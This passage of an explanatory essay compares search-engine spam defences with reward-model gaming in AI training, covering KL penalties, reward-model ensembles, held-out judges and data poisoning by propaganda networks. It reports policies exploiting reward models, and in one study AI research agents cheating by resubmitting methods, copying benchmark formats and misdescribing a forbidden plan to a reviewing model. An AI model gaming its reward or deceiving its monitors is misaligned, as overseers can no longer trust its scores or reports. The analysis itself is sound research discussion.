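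The policy was too weak for these problems, as Wen and colleagues' policy was when it couldn't see the whole story. A stronger one might have raised its reward by solving more of them. But process reward models have problems in training outside this experiment too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that these models are often better than whole-answer reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but that in training their noisier scores can lead to severe gaming, and rewards based on the final result can work better. AIME problems have known answers, so comparing the policy's answer with the right one would have given the empty reply no reward.

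### Proof checkers and research proposals

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates mathematics and code, which a program can check, from open-ended tasks that have no automatic check.

Formal proof allows the strictest check. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step against fixed rules. Unlike a process reward model, which estimates whether a step looks right, Lean accepts a step only if it follows logically, however confident or elegant the text is.

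AI systems have now passed this check on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI (2026) published a Lean version of the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

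Here the check covers almost everything the reward is supposed to measure, which leaves little room for gaming. It doesn't cover the statement of the theorem, so a policy could earn credit by proving something easier than the problem it was given. People therefore have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is far less work than reading the proof.

Research proposals are at the other extreme. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between AI safety proposals in 92 pairs and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77 percent for humans. With 92 pairs, a model choosing at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

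Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November. Two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The test is small, but its results don't suggest that progress on problems whose answers can be reliably checked has carried over to judging which research is worth doing.

Checking claims one at a time would not help much with such proposals, because a proposal can contain only true statements and real references and still describe an experiment that would teach nobody anything. The obvious alternative is to train a judge on experts' choices, but Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that people agree with those choices only about 77 percent of the time. If they are right, the judge would be learning from uncertain labels.

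## How search engines and model trainers responded, and what it achieved

Nobody can check every text claim by claim, so search engines and model developers depend on scores that people can game. They defend those scores by hiding them, repairing them, or limiting how much anyone can optimize for them. Google rarely publishes measurements of how well its defences work. The evidence from model training is better because AI researchers can rerun an experiment with one defence removed, though most of that evidence comes from small models.

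### Secrecy

Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* describes spam mainly as techniques that mimic the signals of good content without delivering it, which is close to a definition of gaming a proxy. Google says it reveals little about how its systems work because of this threat.

Google does reveal some signals. When phones became popular, it told web developers that it would rank mobile-friendly pages highly in searches from phones, according to the notes of Nayak's 2025 call, which the U.S. Department of Justice published as a trial exhibit. A publisher who makes a page work on a phone only to rank higher has still improved the page. Secrecy matters more for signals such as links, which a publisher can buy without improving anything.

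The judgment in Google's antitrust case requires the company to give qualified competitors data on each page in its index, including the page's spam score. In a January 2026 affidavit, Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, objected that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reproduces her argument that spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites and could use leaked scores to choose ones that Google considers low-risk.

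The court ordered the disclosure but limited it to a single snapshot of the index. In the passage quoted by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the court reasoned that one snapshot is enough for a competitor to build its own index, a reason unrelated to spam. The limit still helps Google against spammers, because old scores become less useful to them as sites change. Hougen reported in *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* that Google also keeps its page-quality scores.

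Reid's example is plausible, but it depends on a leak, and Google had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Kim made a related point in a 2025 call, and the U.S. Department of Justice published the notes as another trial exhibit. According to the notes, the internal Google documentation that leaked in 2024 names components of the ranking system but lacks the curves and thresholds, which someone could probably work out from Google's data. If so, a list of signals is much less useful to a spammer than a large set of scored pages.

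Regulators are also making Google say more about its updates. In June 2026 the UK's competition authority told Google to use "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" and explain its rankings more fully to businesses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search* (2026). Google must also give notice of significant changes (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*).

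In November Google announced a core update before releasing it, which was new for the company. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update*, quotes Google's description of the update, which mentions better handling of long, complex questions and better personalised results. Publishers can learn from the announcement roughly when rankings will change, but not which signal to fake.

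### Signals that engineers can take apart

Google's engineers keep most signals simple enough to inspect so that, according to the notes of Kim's call, "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". The notes paraphrase Kim and are not sworn testimony. Their term "hand-crafted" involves less manual work than it might suggest, because someone picks a curve's midpoint by hand only "in the extreme".

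Kim contrasted this with Microsoft's complex machine-learned systems, which Kim considered hard to repair. Google has tried to keep some of this advantage as it adopts language models. Nayak said engineers could break DeepRank's output into parts resembling traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds gave better results. Google also drops signals that stop working as the web changes. But Nayak said Google was rethinking search from the ground up and giving language models a larger role, which could make faults harder to trace.

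An ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no parts to inspect. If it overrates jargon, developers can't directly adjust how much weight it gives jargon. They have to retrain the model, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with counterfactual examples, and then check whether another bias has changed. A rubric is easier to fix because each criterion has its own score.

### Ignoring a gamed signal or punishing the site

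When Google detects bought links, it can just ignore them, or it can also demote the site, as Penguin did until 2016. Suppose a site pays $1,000 for links that will bring in $5,000 if Google misses them. If Google only ignores the links it catches, buying them is profitable on average until Google catches 80 percent. If getting caught also costs the site $10,000 in existing traffic, buying links stops being profitable once Google catches about 27 percent.

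Punishment therefore deters more gaming for the same amount of detection. But an innocent site that Google punishes by mistake also loses $10,000, whereas it might lose very little if Google only ignored a few of its links. Punishment also has little effect on a spammer with a brand-new site, which has no traffic to lose.

Google uses both automated systems, which keep most spam from ranking, and human reviewers, who impose manual actions on some sites. Google has said it sends millions of notices about these actions each year so that site owners can fix the problem and request another review. Schwartz reported in November 2026 that Google may be issuing more of them.

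Withholding credit for a trick and penalizing it are harder to tell apart in AI training. GRPO compares each reply with others to the same prompt, so a reply that loses credit for a trick can fall below the group's average and become less likely without any extra penalty. A larger penalty pushes the policy away from whatever the judge flags, including good replies flagged by mistake, but does not discourage tricks the judge misses.

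### Four spam updates in 2026

Google also changes its defences repeatedly. Rijo (2026) lists this year's spam updates in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*.

| Update | Began | Time to roll out | Days since the previous one began |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March 24 | About 19.5 hours | – |
| June | June 24 | About 2 days | 92 |
| August | August 18 | About 3 days | 55 |
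| September | September 24 | 13 days, 16 hours | 37 |

The intervals between spam updates shrank through September, but the pattern seems to have ended there. *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026) names core updates as the main changes, and by then 69 days had passed since the September spam update began. Four spam updates in a year is still frequent for Google, since Rijo counts only 15 since June 2021.

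More frequent updates could mean Google is responding faster or has more spam to deal with, and the dates alone can't show whether search results improved. Google called the June and September updates "normal" and didn't say which sites or how many searches the September update affected.

### A year of product-review searches

The best independent evidence comes from *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils", first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google released eleven substantial updates in that period.

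The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. These links give a site a reason to praise products it has never tested and to spend money on ranking well. SEO was a $76 billion business in 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

For comparison, Bevendorff and colleagues ran the same searches on a research engine that uses the BM25 formula and that publishers have no reason to target. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that forwards searches to Google.

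| | Google, through Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | Research engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Most frequent sites that were review farms or spam | 24% | 37% | 45% | 13% |
| Most frequent sites that were authentic review sites | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

The research engine returned less spam partly because it returned fewer reviews of any kind. Reviews made up 39 percent of its results, compared with 54 percent of Google's. An affiliate link also doesn't make a review bad, since some careful testers fund their work with commissions. The last two rows are more informative, although they cover only 30 to 62 sites per engine, which two of the researchers classified by judgement.

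Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and simpler, more repetitive text. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but this compares averages over all pages at each rank, and the researchers warn that it cannot predict where a particular page will appear. They also cite a user study of medical websites in which people perceived less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages.

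Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of Google's updates "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived". Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of an update, and pages with many affiliate links became less common after September 2022 and again after February and April 2023. Between updates they slowly returned. This fits the prediction that gaming returns after a crackdown, although the researchers could not see which signals Google had changed.

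The study's results are mixed, though people often cite it as proof that Google got worse. Its introduction says that search engines seem to be losing to spammers, while its conclusion says that Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than before. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. The words on the pages became less varied in all three engines, so removing spam did not clearly bring in better writing.

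Bing's larger share of spam fits Kim's claim that Google's signals are easier to repair, but the engines differ in many other ways. The study also ended before Google's March 2024 policies and much of the growth in AI-written pages. It did not test whether any review was accurate.

### Google's own figures

Google's figures make its defences look much more successful. In a post on spam, Google says it found more than 25 billion spammy pages a day, a figure from around 2019, and stopped most of them from ranking well. The page count measures effort. If a spammer doubles the number of worthless pages and Google catches all the new ones, the count rises but users see no difference.

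In 2024 Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent, a figure closer to what users see. Outsiders can't check this because Google has not published its sample or its definition of low quality. The claim could still be consistent with the findings of Bevendorff and colleagues, which come from an earlier period and a kind of search that attracts unusually heavy gaming.

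### Sites that Google demoted by mistake

Google's updates also hurt sites that seem to have done nothing wrong. HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers, reported in 2024 that Google was sending it hundreds of visitors a day, down from thousands. It said large magazines ranked above it with recommendations that showed little sign of testing. Many independent travel, recipe and hobby sites described similar losses after the helpful content update of September 2023.

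Almost every publisher who loses traffic thinks the loss is undeserved, so Google's response is better evidence than their complaints. In October 2024 it invited about 20 affected publishers to its headquarters. Several wrote afterwards that its staff had apologised and told them their content was not the problem, but Google did not promise that they would recover.

Google says a page can drop in a core update without breaking any rule, because other pages have moved above it. It said its August 2024 core update took publishers' feedback into account and aimed to show more small sites that are useful. Some sites that had lost traffic, including HouseFresh, then regained part of it.

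Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines seemed to be the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared most often, which is consistent with HouseFresh's complaint. They suggest that adding a low-quality review section to a reputable magazine is a profitable strategy.

Nobody outside Google knows how many innocent sites its updates have hurt. Even an accurate classifier would hurt many. Suppose 5 percent of a million sites are spam, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It demotes 45,000 spam sites and 9,500 innocent ones, so about one in six demoted sites is innocent. A site-wide signal then lowers the ranking of every page those sites publish. *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's documentation has described an appeal route in the UK since November 2026.

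### Counterparts in model training

Model developers use several defences that resemble those in search.

| In search | In model training | Main cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a manipulable signal less weight | A KL penalty, or stopping training early | Gives up some real improvement |
| Combining many signals | An ensemble of reward models | Several models must score every reply |
| Updating the ranking systems | Retraining the reward model on fresh human labels | People's time |
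| Keeping signals secret | A held-out judge whose scores never enter training | Needs a stronger judge |

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, the penalty kept the policy closer to that model, but at any given distance the gold score was about the same as without it. In their setting, the penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early. Its weight, β, also needs tuning, because too small a value allows overoptimisation and too large a value prevents real improvement.

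The penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as the errors get larger. For example, if the chance that the reward model overrates a reply by more than t points is 1/t², a policy can exploit the worst errors while hardly changing on average.

| The policy seeks replies overrated by at least | Their share of replies before | Their share after | Rise in average score, at least | KL divergence |
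|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 points | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | About 100 points | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 points | 0.02 |

In the second row, the score rises ten times as much and the penalty is smaller. The policy can keep raising its penalised reward at any value of β by exploiting rarer and larger errors. At least 99 percent of its replies are the same as before, so true quality barely changes. If the errors followed a normal distribution with variance 1, raising the average error by 100 points would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000.

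Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also looked for heavy-tailed errors in open reward models, but their findings were consistent with light tails. The result therefore shows a limit on what a KL penalty can guarantee, but gives little reason to think that heavy tails explain the failures seen so far. Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out unlimited errors.

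Small, common errors are a more ordinary problem. If a tenth of the starting model's replies use jargon, a policy can use jargon every time with a KL divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3. Picking the best of 60,000 replies produces more than four times that divergence, so a penalty loose enough to allow much improvement would probably allow the jargon too.

Stopping training early avoids some of the damage if developers can tell when quality peaks. The training score usually keeps rising after that, so they need a stronger and more expensive judge to detect the peak, as in the Rubric Dropout experiments.

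### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and can use the lowest score, on the assumption that a trick is unlikely to inflate every score. In this invented example, one trick inflates the scores from two of the three models, while all three score jargon slightly too high.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
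| Plain | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| With the trick | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| With jargon | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Using the average rewards the trick most. Using the lowest score stops that, but jargon now wins.

Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They found that ensembles of reward models with conservative scoring almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and worked best in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately, but policies still exploited errors shared by all the members.

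Different reward models are likely to make the same errors when scoring signs of expertise. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were all trained on the same comparisons, in which annotators slightly favoured jargon. Adding more models trained on those comparisons would mostly reproduce the preference for jargon.

### Fresh labels and held-out judges

Developers can also have people compare the policy's latest replies, then retrain the reward model on their choices. This exposes the reward model to tricks that did not exist when people made the first comparisons. Anthropic researchers led by Yuntao Bai described doing this weekly in 2022. Crowd workers preferred the resulting model to one trained without the updates, even when both were trained on the same amount of data.

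A developer who keeps retraining can settle on the wrong weight, like the engine in Frankel and Kartik's model that keeps re-estimating a manipulated signal. New labels also can't correct an error that labellers don't notice. Wang and colleagues argue that an evaluator and a policy that keep adapting to each other may preserve their shared blind spots. This hypothesis is plausible for specialist answers because crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment failed to penalise factual errors.

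A held-out judge grades the policy's replies, but the policy isn't trained on those grades. This gives developers some of the secrecy that Google wants. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel exposed many undeserved credits this way. But the panel preferred the trained answers when it used the rubrics and the original answers when it didn't, so a separate judge is little help if it works from the same flawed criteria.

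The judge also becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose among models, because the winning model's score is probably partly due to luck. To measure how good that model is, they need another test that they haven't used to choose models.

### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) combined several of these defences, with AI agents doing the research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and their task was to reduce ten failures in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty.

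Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

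The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. One that closes 40 percent of the gap on each benchmark gets 40 percent by both measures. The agents therefore gained nothing by gaming one benchmark and neglecting another, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument for rewarding several signs together. Google combines its top-level signals in a similar way, because a weighted sum of logarithms ranks pages in the same order as a weighted geometric mean.

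The researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all cases to simulated conversations that tested for the same failure. Training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised, which supports using several.

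The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, but they acknowledge that other abilities could have suffered.

Chen and colleagues also tested ideas that 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. The comparison is stronger evidence that many attempts with feedback help than that the agents had better ideas.

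The researchers also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, much as a developer can do with private variants on Chatbot Arena. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or misdescribed a forbidden plan to the reviewing model. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and the researchers used none as a final result. These figures include only the cheating the monitor caught, and the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

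In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The training targeted the same kind of audit, so the small gap doesn't show that the two models behave almost equally well in general.

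Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no such measure, and that automated work on it could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Expertise presents the same difficulty. Agents can train a model to resist a user's false belief when the benchmark's author knows the right answer, but they have no dependable score to improve on specialist questions that nobody has reliably graded.

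## Does the inference from search to reward models hold?

The argument that reward models will repeat the history of search has three premises:

1. Search engines and reward models both score signs of expertise, because neither can observe expertise itself.
2. In both settings, some process looks for high scores and keeps whatever produces them, whether or not the text is any good.
3. The owner of the scorer cannot repair it as fast as that process finds its faults.

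If all three premises hold, signs of expertise that non-experts can easily produce should lose their value in AI training, as they did in search. The premises describe search well, but each faces a serious objection when applied to reward models. Data filters need separate treatment because most people who write the text being filtered have no interest in its score.

### What a judge can know

Google's engineers once accepted the premise about signs of expertise and stated it more bluntly. A slide from a 2016 staff presentation reads, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* attributes the slide to Eric Lehman. In the slides, released as a trial exhibit by Google (2023), Lehman explained that Google watched how people reacted to documents and memorised their responses. According to other Google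 slides, people are "different and erratic", so their behaviour gives only statistical correlations.

An LLM judge does read the document, and it may know the subject better than the writer. Google has added more language models to its ranking since 2016, so Lehman's description is out of date even for search. But a judge's knowledge varies by question. In Yin and colleagues' test, a confident tone rarely misled judges about common misconceptions, but invented references often did. The best model in the TASTE test barely did better than guessing on research proposals.

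For training, the judge needs to be able to check the answers that the policy gets wrong. Developers often train both models on much the same web text, so the judge probably lacks some of the knowledge that the policy lacks. This is an inference, and how much their gaps overlap will vary between pairs of models.

Suppose a judge can check the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. Before training, the policy gets 60 of those 80 right, plus 10 of the 20 that the judge can't check, and it usually hedges when it is wrong. Training could teach it to answer all 80 correctly and to sound certain about the other 20, where the judge can reward only an answer's style. Accuracy would rise from 70 to 90 percent. But the policy would still get half of those 20 wrong, and readers could no longer tell from its tone which ones.

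So the objection succeeds for questions the judge can check. Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the reading experiment also supports this, since accuracy rose once the policy and the reward model both had access to the story. The premise still holds for questions beyond the judge's knowledge, which probably include many that people would take to a specialist.

### Searching for high scores without a motive

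Publishers are paid to rank highly, while a policy starts as a model of human text and has no stake in its score. A policy might therefore seem to have no reason to look for faults in the reward model.

Wahi answers that an optimiser can exploit a scorer's weakness without representing it, just by keeping the outputs that score well. In one production system, an automated process repeatedly revised the instructions for a model that identified defects. One revision adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of the model's explanations that the judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

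To isolate this premise, imagine a search engine that writes every page it ranks. It has no outside publishers and sells no advertising, so nobody profits from a bad page. For each query it drafts several pages, scores them with a fixed formula and shows the one with the highest score. Suppose one draft in 200 contains an invented statistic, and the formula scores that draft above any honest one.

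| Drafts per query | Chance that a page with an invented statistic wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The engine has removed every spammer and still fills its results with invented statistics, because it selects the pages its formula scores highest, just as best-of-n sampling selects among a policy's replies. A flaw can therefore be selected without anyone trying to game the formula, provided that the drafts sometimes contain the flaw and the formula rewards it.

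Starting from human text helps with those two conditions. If the engine never drafted an invented statistic, selection couldn't find one. Wahi also points out that an imperfect score doesn't always lead to gaming, for example when it overrates every reply by the same amount.

Staying close to the starting model gives some protection too. Let M be the range of the scorer's errors, from its worst underrating to its worst overrating. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that

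change in average overrating ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

If M is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.08 can gain at most 0.1 from additional overrating. At a KL divergence of 2, the limit is 0.5, which is the whole range of the errors, so the inequality guarantees nothing useful. By the usual formula for best-of-n, picking the best of 19 replies already gives a KL divergence of about 2. The inequality is therefore useful only for small changes to the policy, and developers usually want larger ones.

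Motive does affect how people and models game a score. Spammers buy old domains, hack other people's sites and concentrate on the topics where visitors bring in the most money. A policy that can only write replies can't buy domains or hack sites, and training pushes it towards high scores on whatever prompts the developer chose. AI agents with more access have more ways to game a score. Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment cheated, although they had no money at stake.

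### Repair, rollback and access to the score

Google can demote a page for gaming its rankings, but the publisher still knows how the trick worked. A trainer owns both the policy and the reward model, so it can restore a version of the policy from before it learned the trick, then repair the reward model before training again. Restoring the earlier version also removes everything else the policy had learned since. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o when it withdrew its sycophantic update.

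However, training queries the scorer far more often than a publisher can. For example, a run with 500 steps, 128 prompts per step and eight replies per prompt would produce 512,000 exact scores. A publisher who changed one page a week and checked its rank would need almost 10,000 years to make as many observations.

The comparison is less lopsided for publishers as a group. A million publishers each making one change a week would produce 52 million observations a year, and SEO consultants and software companies pool some of what they learn. But publishers see ranks instead of scores, and they keep many discoveries to themselves, whereas in training every score can change the same policy.

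A second thought experiment isolates the effect of access. In it, an ordinary content farm can read the ranking function's gradient, meaning how much a page's score would rise for a small increase in each signal. The farm's writers know no more than before, and Google can still change the formula at any time.

For a signal that enters the score as w log s, the gradient is w / s. Suppose the farm's page has 200 links and cites five sources, with these invented weights and prices:

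| Signal | Weight | Current amount | Cost of one more | Gain in score per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 | 200 | $10 | 0.002 |
| Cited sources | 1 | 5 | $2 | 0.1 |

Links have four times the weight of citations, but the same money raises the score 50 times as much when spent on citations. An ordinary farm might need months of trial and error to learn this, while the farm with the gradient knows at once and can respond the same day if Google changes the weights. Faster repairs would therefore achieve little unless they made honest work the cheapest way to gain points, which is Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition.

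A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has less information than this farm. It receives a score for each complete reply, and the training algorithm estimates which changes helped by comparing many replies. The policy is still much closer to the imaginary farm than to a real publisher.

Wahi also distinguishes adapting to a fixed scorer from a contest in which the scorer changes too. Google changes its formula while publishers are still testing it. Developers of reward models often leave them unchanged for a whole training run, so the policy can keep exploiting a fault until the run ends, however quickly the developer could repair it afterwards.

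A trainer can roll back an update only after someone notices that quality has fallen, and the training score won't show the drop. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they would be much less likely to notice an update that made answers about rare diseases slightly less accurate and more convincing. The trainer's advantage is therefore large for visible faults but may be small for errors that only a specialist can see. For those errors, the premise should be about how long they go undetected rather than how long repairs take.

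### Who writes for training data?

Data filters, like search engines, evaluate text written by independent authors. But most of these authors get no visitors or payment when their work enters a training corpus, so they have no motive to game a filter. *AI is part of your online audience* notes that publishers worry about language models paraphrasing their work and costing them subscriptions or advertising revenue.

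A few writers do want their work in training data. The essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that much of the value of recent writing lies in getting it into language models. The blogger Goedecke wrote more partly to get into training data early. *Where should one post to get into the training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether more links or a welcoming message to crawlers would help.

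In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander doubts that such efforts will change what AI systems believe. He argues that developers' later training will outweigh the text, and that one essay would be a tiny share of the training data anyway. These writers mostly want models to learn what they sincerely think. Their interest shows that some people want to influence models, but not that anyone is faking quality to get past a filter.

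The evidence about propaganda is stronger. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says the Pravda network is almost certainly intended to shape the answers of language models. The researchers found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of a monthly crawl, which contains about two billion items. Most of the pages are also too recent for the model DFRLab tested, so the researchers could not check whether any model had learned them.

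Other campaigns had mixed results. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Common Crawl saved many sites in a pro-China network without their text, because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load it. The people behind these sites evidently didn't know how to make their text readable to the crawler, or weren't trying to.

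Israel's government hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by the former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, under a contract to produce websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner (*Israel funds front websites*) that he was trying to influence chatbots, and said that the sites corrected false claims and disclosed who paid for them. The newspaper could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.

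The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million and says most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month. It reports that disinformation experts who reviewed an analysis of chatbot answers and training data thought the campaign was working. Parscale's team also claimed success but declined to provide data. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* says Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a contractor has a similar incentive. The quoted contract language could also cover pages a chatbot retrieves while answering, so it doesn't establish that the firm was targeting training data.

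Developers can block a site from retrieval at any time, but DFRLab says they must retrain a model to remove what it has already learned from that site. Some developers now filter training data in advance. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text, which its developers justify partly by citing the more than 3.6 million articles the Pravda network produced in 2024.

An outsider who relies on comments under other people's pages has much less control than a publisher, who can adjust one page and watch its Google rank. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, the outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus, which is feasible with software.

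### How a corpus can get worse without gaming

Governments can influence training data without writing text for that purpose. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers trained an older Llama model on 6,400 state-coordinated documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese became more favourable to the government nearly 80 percent of the time.

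The state presumably produced most of this text for human readers. Waight and colleagues infer that governments now have a stronger incentive to control media to shape language models. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about future behaviour. The risk is greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

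Reputable news sites are also increasingly disallowing AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined robots.txt files, where a site states which crawlers may visit. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23 percent in September 2023, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

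Suppose a crawler that obeys robots.txt files visits 1,000 reputable sites and 200 that publish misinformation. If half of the reputable sites and 5 percent of the misinformation sites block it, misinformation sites rise from 17 to 28 percent of the sites it can crawl, even though nobody has gamed anything. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) likewise warns that uneven blocking may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content. The effect on a finished corpus could be smaller, because some publishers that block crawlers sell access to their archives, and developers filter what they collect.

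The closest parallel to content farms comes from people AI companies pay to write training data. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained about a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with work by experts. From March 2023 to April 2024, contributors reportedly submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former workers said some projects required degrees but nobody checked them, and that many of the spammers got paid.

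Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before anything reached customers. If the documents are accurate, they show what we would expect from the history of search when someone pays for expertise they can't verify. This also suggests that data filters are protected mainly by authors' lack of a financial motive to game them, since authors who earn money from being included behave much more like SEO publishers.

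### Readers who can leave and readers who can't tell

The optimistic reading of the search record is that gaming never made search useless. People still rely on Google after more than two decades of link farms, content farms and fake authors. Google's explanation, in one set of slides, is that the "magic" of search comes from a two-way dialogue in which users' actions teach the system. A reader who opens a bad page can go back and choose another, and Google can learn from both choices.

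Developers of language models have some advantages that Google lacked, including control of the policy and judges that can read, so by this reasoning they should be able to do at least as well. But the search engines people still use are the ones that coped with gaming, and judging by them alone leaves out others people relied on, such as AltaVista. "Useful" is also a weaker standard than "accurate". Nayak's evidence was that people searched more as Google's quality score rose, but they might also do so if the results were convincing and sometimes wrong.

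Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He thinks people evolved to resist persuasion by other people, so their ability to recognise good arguments will fail under enough pressure. He expects an AI trained on human ratings to find sentences that defeat it. The search record provides no direct test of this, because human publishers wrote most of the pages.

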